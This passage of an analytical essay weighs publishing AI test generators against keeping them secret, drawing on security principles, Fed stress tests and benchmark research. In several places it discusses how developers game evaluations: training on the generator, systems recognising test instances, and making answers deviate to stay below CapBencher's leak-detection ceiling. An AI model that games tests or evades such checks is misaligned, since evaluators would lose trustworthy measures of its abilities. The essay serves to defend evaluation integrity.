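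How quickly a published generator becomes outdated is an open question and probably differs between markets. Leibo and colleagues propose adding newer agents to the partner populations over time. This makes scores from different years hard to compare, so an evaluator might run each new system once with the old partners and once with the current ones.

An evaluation can use the other entrants as partners, as the Concordia final did. This keeps the population up to date with little extra work, and nobody can know all the partners before the freeze. But an entrant's score then depends on who else enters.

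## How much of the generator to publish

The argument for publishing a generator and hiding only the seeds has four premises:

1. Secrets leak sooner or later.
2. A seed is easier to guard than a whole program, and easier to replace after a leak.
3. If outsiders can read a design, they find errors that the evaluator can then correct.
4. Knowing the design doesn't help an adversary who lacks the seed.

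All four are true of a good cipher. The first three are also largely true of a test, but publishing the generator has a drawback, because a developer who knows it has a real advantage.

### Secrets that leak through use

A secret generator leaks even if nobody steals its code, because every test reveals some of its output. A developer that runs the tested system on its own servers receives all 1,000 test markets and can see that they have 3 to 12 sellers, last 100 days and always include two supply shocks. Exams for people leak more slowly. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) points out that human candidates remember little of a test, whereas an AI provider can store every question. Such leaks also favour developers whose systems have been tested before, while publishing the generator gives everybody the same information.

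A seed is the better secret because it is easy to replace, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on hiding the generator. That doesn't mean the generator has to be published, since hiding it as well leaves the seed just as secret. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* likewise objects mainly to obscurity as the main protection. Its alternative, "security by transparency", is a set of principles for deciding what to disclose to whom, which doesn't require disclosing every detail.

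### Errors that outsiders find

Security researchers often cite Linus's law, which holds that if enough people look, every bug will be easy for someone to find. Many companies now pay outsiders who report flaws. Test generators have plenty of flaws too, such as the defective tasks Sileo and colleagues found in Reasoning Gym and the off-by-one error in Trashchenkov's scorer.

Publishing old instances lets people find some errors without the code. For example, anyone with enough RAVEN puzzles could discover that the eight answer choices are enough to identify the correct one. A faulty scorer is much harder to find without the code. But publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will look. Reasoning Gym's defective tasks were public before Sileo and colleagues audited them.

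It also matters who checks the code. The US Federal Reserve proposed in 2025 to open the models behind its bank stress tests to public comment. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warned that banks would object to whatever raised their capital requirements and ignore places where the models underestimated risk. Developers have the same incentive to be selective. Suppose the market test's scoring code has 20 errors, ten that each lower a system's score by one point and ten that each raise it by one, so that they cancel out. If developers report eight of the errors that lower their scores and nobody reports the others, the corrected test overstates fair pricing by eight points. Academics have less reason to be selective, so an evaluator might pay them to audit the code. The audit could be confidential, but then the public would have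 to trust the evaluator's choice of auditors.

### Why knowing the design helps

A good cipher is designed so that someone with its code can encrypt billions of messages under their own keys and still learn nothing useful about a message encrypted under another key. A test generator can't have this property, because all its instances require the skill that the test measures. Practice on one seed therefore helps with the others.

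Knowing the design gives no advantage in memorising the test, because the code doesn't reveal which markets the system will face. But the code makes it easy to train on the generator's output, and it can reveal clues, such as round costs, by which a system could recognise a test. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* concedes that disclosing a metric can make it easier to game, and says this problem has no good analogue in security.

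Hiding the generator's code makes it harder to train a model on similar tasks, and harder for the model to recognize the test, but it doesn't prevent either. Entrants in the ARC-AGI competitions, for example, wrote their own generators after studying the public tasks.

### Public design, private content

When a test is secret, the public has to trust the evaluator, who may have a stake in the result. Truong and colleagues give the example of SEAL, a set of rankings by Scale AI that uses unpublished questions. Researchers can't check the results or study which questions a model got wrong. Scale AI also supplies training data to AI developers, so its clients could gain an advantage if that data resembles the test.

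The usual objection to publication is that it turns a test into a training target. GPT-4 solved all ten of a set of older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. This is good evidence against publishing fixed questions before a test, but only weak evidence against publishing a generator, because fresh seeds also prevent memorisation.

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise that divides a benchmark into two parts. The content consists of the questions, the answer keys, the rule for marking answers and the method of combining marks into a score. The design consists of what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They would keep the content private and publish the design. Their model is the SAT, a US university entrance exam, which keeps its current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores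 predict university grades. They rate four AI benchmarks as follows:

| Benchmark | Privacy of content | Openness of design |
|---|---|---|
| Face Recognition Vendor Test (NIST) | Medium to high | Moderate |
| SEAL (Scale AI) | High | Low to moderate |
| Chatbot Arena | Medium to high | Moderate |
| HELM (Stanford University) | Low | High |

None of the four combines fully private content with a fully public design. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and the cases illustrate their proposal without testing it.

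The compromise keeps more secret than Kerckhoffs's principle would. Under these definitions, a generator's scoring code is content, so the evaluator would hide it. Truong and colleagues argue that Chatbot Arena's fixed, public rating formula encourages developers to optimise for it. But the worst abuse they mention, Meta's private testing, depended on withholding scores, not on knowing the formula.

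A better argument for hiding some of the scoring comes from an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, which Truong and colleagues describe. The evaluator announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random. In the market test, fair prices might count for 70% and reliable supply for 30%, or the reverse. A developer that doesn't know which set will apply has to work on both goals. This can work better than the best fully open scheme if the developer knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does and dislikes risk. The evaluator could commit to the chosen weights before the test.

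### A developer that has to guess

Hiding the range of tasks can even encourage developers to prepare for situations that the evaluator didn't think of. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model this as a game. The world contains a finite set F of tasks. A system θ scores f(θ) on task f, and μ(f) is that task's share of real use. The evaluator wants to maximise the average mark in real use:

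u(θ) = Σ μ(f) f(θ)

The evaluator and the developer each know only some of the tasks, and the developer may know some that the evaluator has missed. The developer wants only a high score. The evaluator announces how it will select and score tasks, the developer builds a system, and then the evaluator selects the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator uses a fixed, published set that omits some tasks, no scoring rule can guarantee that the developer builds the best system for real use. In the proof, one omitted task matters so much that a different system would be better. Such a case is always possible, but the proof doesn't show how common it is.

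Suppose instead that the evaluator keeps its tasks secret and picks one at random for the test. The developer will train for whatever it thinks might come up. Let b(f) be the probability it gives to task f. The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between b and μ, so it runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). If B is the largest difference that two systems can have on any one task, then

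loss in real use ≤ 4B × TV(μ, b)

In the earlier example, 60% of real markets have two sellers, but the generator never makes such markets. A developer that can't read the code might guess that 55% of test markets have two sellers. If it is right about the proportions among the other markets, TV is 0.05, and the loss is at most 20 points. Once it reads the code, it knows the test has no two-seller markets, so TV is at least 0.6. The bound then exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing.

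This is a reason to hide even a generator with no bugs. The developer may prepare for two-seller markets because it wrongly believes the test includes them. Keeping only the seed secret can't have this effect, because the developer can see from the published code which types of market are worth preparing for. But hiding the generator doesn't help if the developer assumes that the test resembles older public ones, or if it has never thought about two-seller markets either.

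The effect also wears off. One task gives a very noisy score, so the evaluator will want to use k tasks per round, which reduces the variance to about σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on different tasks. After t rounds the developer has seen m = kt tasks. If it began with accurate beliefs about real use and now adapts them to the test, then

loss in real use ≤ 4B × m / (m + |F|)

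|F| is the total number of tasks. With 10,000 tasks, the bound after ten rounds is about 4 points at 10 tasks per round and about 36 points at 100. The formula gives the developer's initial belief as much weight as 10,000 observations, which seems high. A developer that changed its mind faster would specialise sooner.

The remedy is to keep correcting the test. In each round of the model, the evaluator finds a kind of task that the test lacks, for instance through users' complaints, and shifts a share ρ of the test towards it. The loss may grow at first as the developer learns what the test covers. Later, the upper bound on the loss shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ρ per round, down to a remainder that depends on how well the corrections fit. Changing only the seeds does not have this effect, because it doesn't add the missing kinds of task.

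Truong and colleagues also derive how many tasks to use per round. When ρ|F| is large compared with σ², the best number is roughly σ√(ρ|F|). For 10,000 tasks, σ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1, that is about 13. An average over 13 tasks has a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is far too large for ranking similar systems. The number is so small because the formula adds the variance of the score to the loss in real use, giving a unit of each equal weight. An evaluator that needs precise scores would use many more tasks and accept faster leakage.

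To illustrate the theory, the researchers estimated eight underlying skills from 48 AI systems' answers to 13,542 questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They then simulated a pool of 400 tasks in which the evaluator knew only the 90 that needed none of four hidden skills. When the test was secret, simulated developers who knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best possible system. When the test tasks were published, they didn't come close, no matter how many tasks the evaluator published. Over 200 rounds, the worst results came from showing many tasks and correcting slowly.

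The simulated developers follow the theory's assumptions, so these results can't show how companies behave. The simulation also gives each developer a fixed budget, so improving one skill leaves less for the others. In real systems, training on one skill often improves others, which would make specialisation less harmful.

### Bank stress tests

The same choice has long been debated in US bank regulation. Every year the Federal Reserve calculates how large banks would fare in an imagined recession, and the results help determine how much capital they must hold. The 2026 scenario has unemployment reaching 10% and house prices falling by about 30%, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Fed estimates each bank's losses using models that for years it described only in outline, partly so that banks couldn't load up on assets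 whose risk the models underestimated.

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) analyses this with a bank that can buy a safe or a risky asset. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only a rough estimate from a model. A bank that buys the safe asset always passes. One that buys the risky asset passes if the estimate is above a pass mark. A bank that fails has to sell the asset and suffers a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

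Suppose the safe asset pays $1. The risky one pays $2 in normal times and ω dollars in a crisis, which has a probability of 20%. The bank's average gain from choosing the risky asset is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2ω − 1 = 0.6 + 0.2ω

This is always positive. If a crisis also costs the rest of society $3.50, society's average gain is 0.2ω − 0.1, which is positive only if ω is above 50 cents.

A bank that knows the estimate will buy the asset if it would pass, even if it would be nearly worthless in a crisis. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to consider the risk of failing. With an asset worth 50 cents in a crisis, the bank gains 70 cents if the asset passes. If failing costs the bank $1.40, buying is worthwhile only if the chance of passing is at least two in three. The regulator can set the pass mark so that such an asset has exactly that chance. The bank will then buy better assets, which are more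 likely to pass, and avoid worse ones.

If failing costs the bank only 35 cents, it will buy an asset with a one-in-three chance of passing. To discourage worse purchases, the regulator would have to make the test so hard that it often rejects good assets. The regulator may do better to reveal part of its estimate, such as whether it is above a cutoff. A low estimate discourages the bank from buying, so the test needn't be as hard. But a high estimate encourages the bank to buy assets it knows are bad.

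Leitner and Williams prove that full secrecy always beats full disclosure if the regulator can choose the pass mark freely. Disclosure is better if very different banks have to meet the same pass mark, because a mark that restrains reckless banks makes cautious ones avoid good investments. Secret scoring could make AI developers too cautious in the same way. A developer might stop its pricing system from raising prices in a genuine shortage, for fear that the test counts this as collusion. Most public AI tests apply one standard to very different developers, which in this model favours disclosure.

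The Fed has chosen disclosure. In the staff memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) set out a plan to publish the models' equations, variables and coefficients every year and to invite comments on scenarios and important model changes. They expected public feedback to improve the models, and more openness to help banks plan and increase confidence in the tests. They also acknowledged that banks might all come to rely on the same models, and that updates might be delayed while risks built up.

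The plan includes something like a freeze, in that the test projects each bank's position from 30 September instead of 31 December, before the Fed publishes its proposed scenarios around 15 October. Banks therefore can't adjust most of their holdings to that year's scenario, although the dates for trading positions differ. But they can study the models all year and arrange their holdings before the next 30 September, much as a developer can train on a public generator without knowing the seeds.

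Barr, a Fed governor then and now, expected banks to do that and complained that the Fed admitted in its proposal that gaming would increase but didn't estimate by how much. He also objected that the Fed was publishing the details before asking whether it should, because there would be no way to "un-disclose them". Similarly, an evaluator that keeps its generator secret can still publish it later, but can't reverse that decision.

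In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that the banks' capital requirements would stay unchanged until 2027, when the models could reflect public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, saw this as the stagnation he had predicted. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board approved the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September. 鲍 writes in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the final rules are close to the 2025 proposal, that Barr cast the only vote against, and that the Fed will average each bank's results over two years from 2028.

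It is too early to say whether banks will game the Fed's models more now that they are published. Banks would have to hold large amounts of particular assets to do so, whereas practising on a test generator takes only computing time, so AI developers may be more tempted. The Fed's results also impose legal requirements, and banks had sued for more openness. People who run a voluntary AI ranking have less of an obligation to explain how it works.

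### Publishing part of a generator, or publishing it later

An evaluator has several options between publishing everything except the seed and publishing nothing:

| Option | Main protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything except the seed | Outsiders can find errors and check scores | Developers can train on the generator and learn to recognise its output |
| Hide the parameter ranges | Developers can't prepare for the exact ranges | Nobody can check whether the ranges match real use |
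| Withhold some families | The withheld families can reveal generator training | Outsiders can't inspect those families |
| Publish the generator when it retires | Developers can't train on its code while it is in use | Errors emerge after people have relied on the scores |
| Build a new generator each round | Knowledge of old generators helps less | The work is expensive and scores are hard to compare |

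In the market example, the evaluator could publish the code but keep the ranges for the numbers of sellers and shocks in a private file. Developers would then have to guess the ranges for practice. They might train on markets with 2 to 50 sellers and up to ten shocks, which is probably better preparation for real use than 3 to 12 sellers and exactly two shocks. But a developer that sees the test markets learns the ranges in the first round. The evaluator can easily change them, though this also changes the difficulty. The generator's worst flaw, the lack of two-seller markets, would also be in the private file, where outsiders couldn't see it.

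Withholding some families helps detect whether a model trained on the generator, which fresh seeds can't do. Suppose an older model that never trained on the generator scores 62% on the published families and 60% on the withheld ones, while a new model scores 96% and 64%. The new model's gain of 34 points on the published families but only 4 on the withheld ones suggests that it trained on the generator. The held-out partners in Melting Pot serve a similar purpose. But the check needs many withheld families. With ten families and a within-family correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of markets gives no more information than about 33 independent ones, and the 95% margin of error is about 14 points. Each use also shows developers what the withheld families contain.

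Publishing a generator when it is retired resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a security flaw privately and publish it after a delay. If the evaluator commits to the code at the start, outsiders can later confirm that it used the same code throughout. They can also recalculate old scores, look for bugs and measure how much training on the generator helps on other tests. The delay should be short if people base important decisions on the scores. The next generator must be substantially different, because developers will train on the old one.

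Building a new generator every round gives developers the least chance to prepare, but it leaves little time to find errors before the test and may be too slow. Truong and colleagues report that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers were producing hundreds a year. It takes less work to add a few new families each round, keep some old ones for comparison and publish the retired ones.

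### Publishing questions with a ceiling on honest scores

An evaluator that publishes its questions can design them so that leaked answers show up in the scores. *CapBencher* proposes changing each question so that it has several correct answers, then publishing only one of them, chosen at random. For example, a question might ask for the competitive price plus either one or two cents, and let the system choose which. With two correct answers per question, even a perfect system would match the published answer only half the time, so a score well above 50% suggests that it has seen the answers.

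With 1,000 such questions, a perfect system's score has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The chance of reaching 56% without a leak is less than one in 10,000. The method needs no private questions for comparison, and *CapBencher* reports that it accurately detected overfitting across a range of benchmarks and models.

The alarm is less sensitive for weaker systems. A system that can solve 60% of the questions would score about 30% without memorising any answers, and it could memorise more than a quarter of the published answers before its expected score reached 50%. A developer that knows about the ceiling could also make the system give some answers other than the published ones to stay below it.

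The random answers also make scores less precise, although better systems still tend to score higher. Two systems that solve 80% and 90% of the original questions would score about 40% and 45%, and telling them apart with the same confidence takes about eight times as many questions. That is a lot of extra questions for little benefit when the seeds are fresh and secret, because the system can't have memorised the answers. The alarm is more useful for fixed question sets and for instances from published seeds. It can't detect generator training, because practice on other markets doesn't help a system guess which answer the evaluator published.
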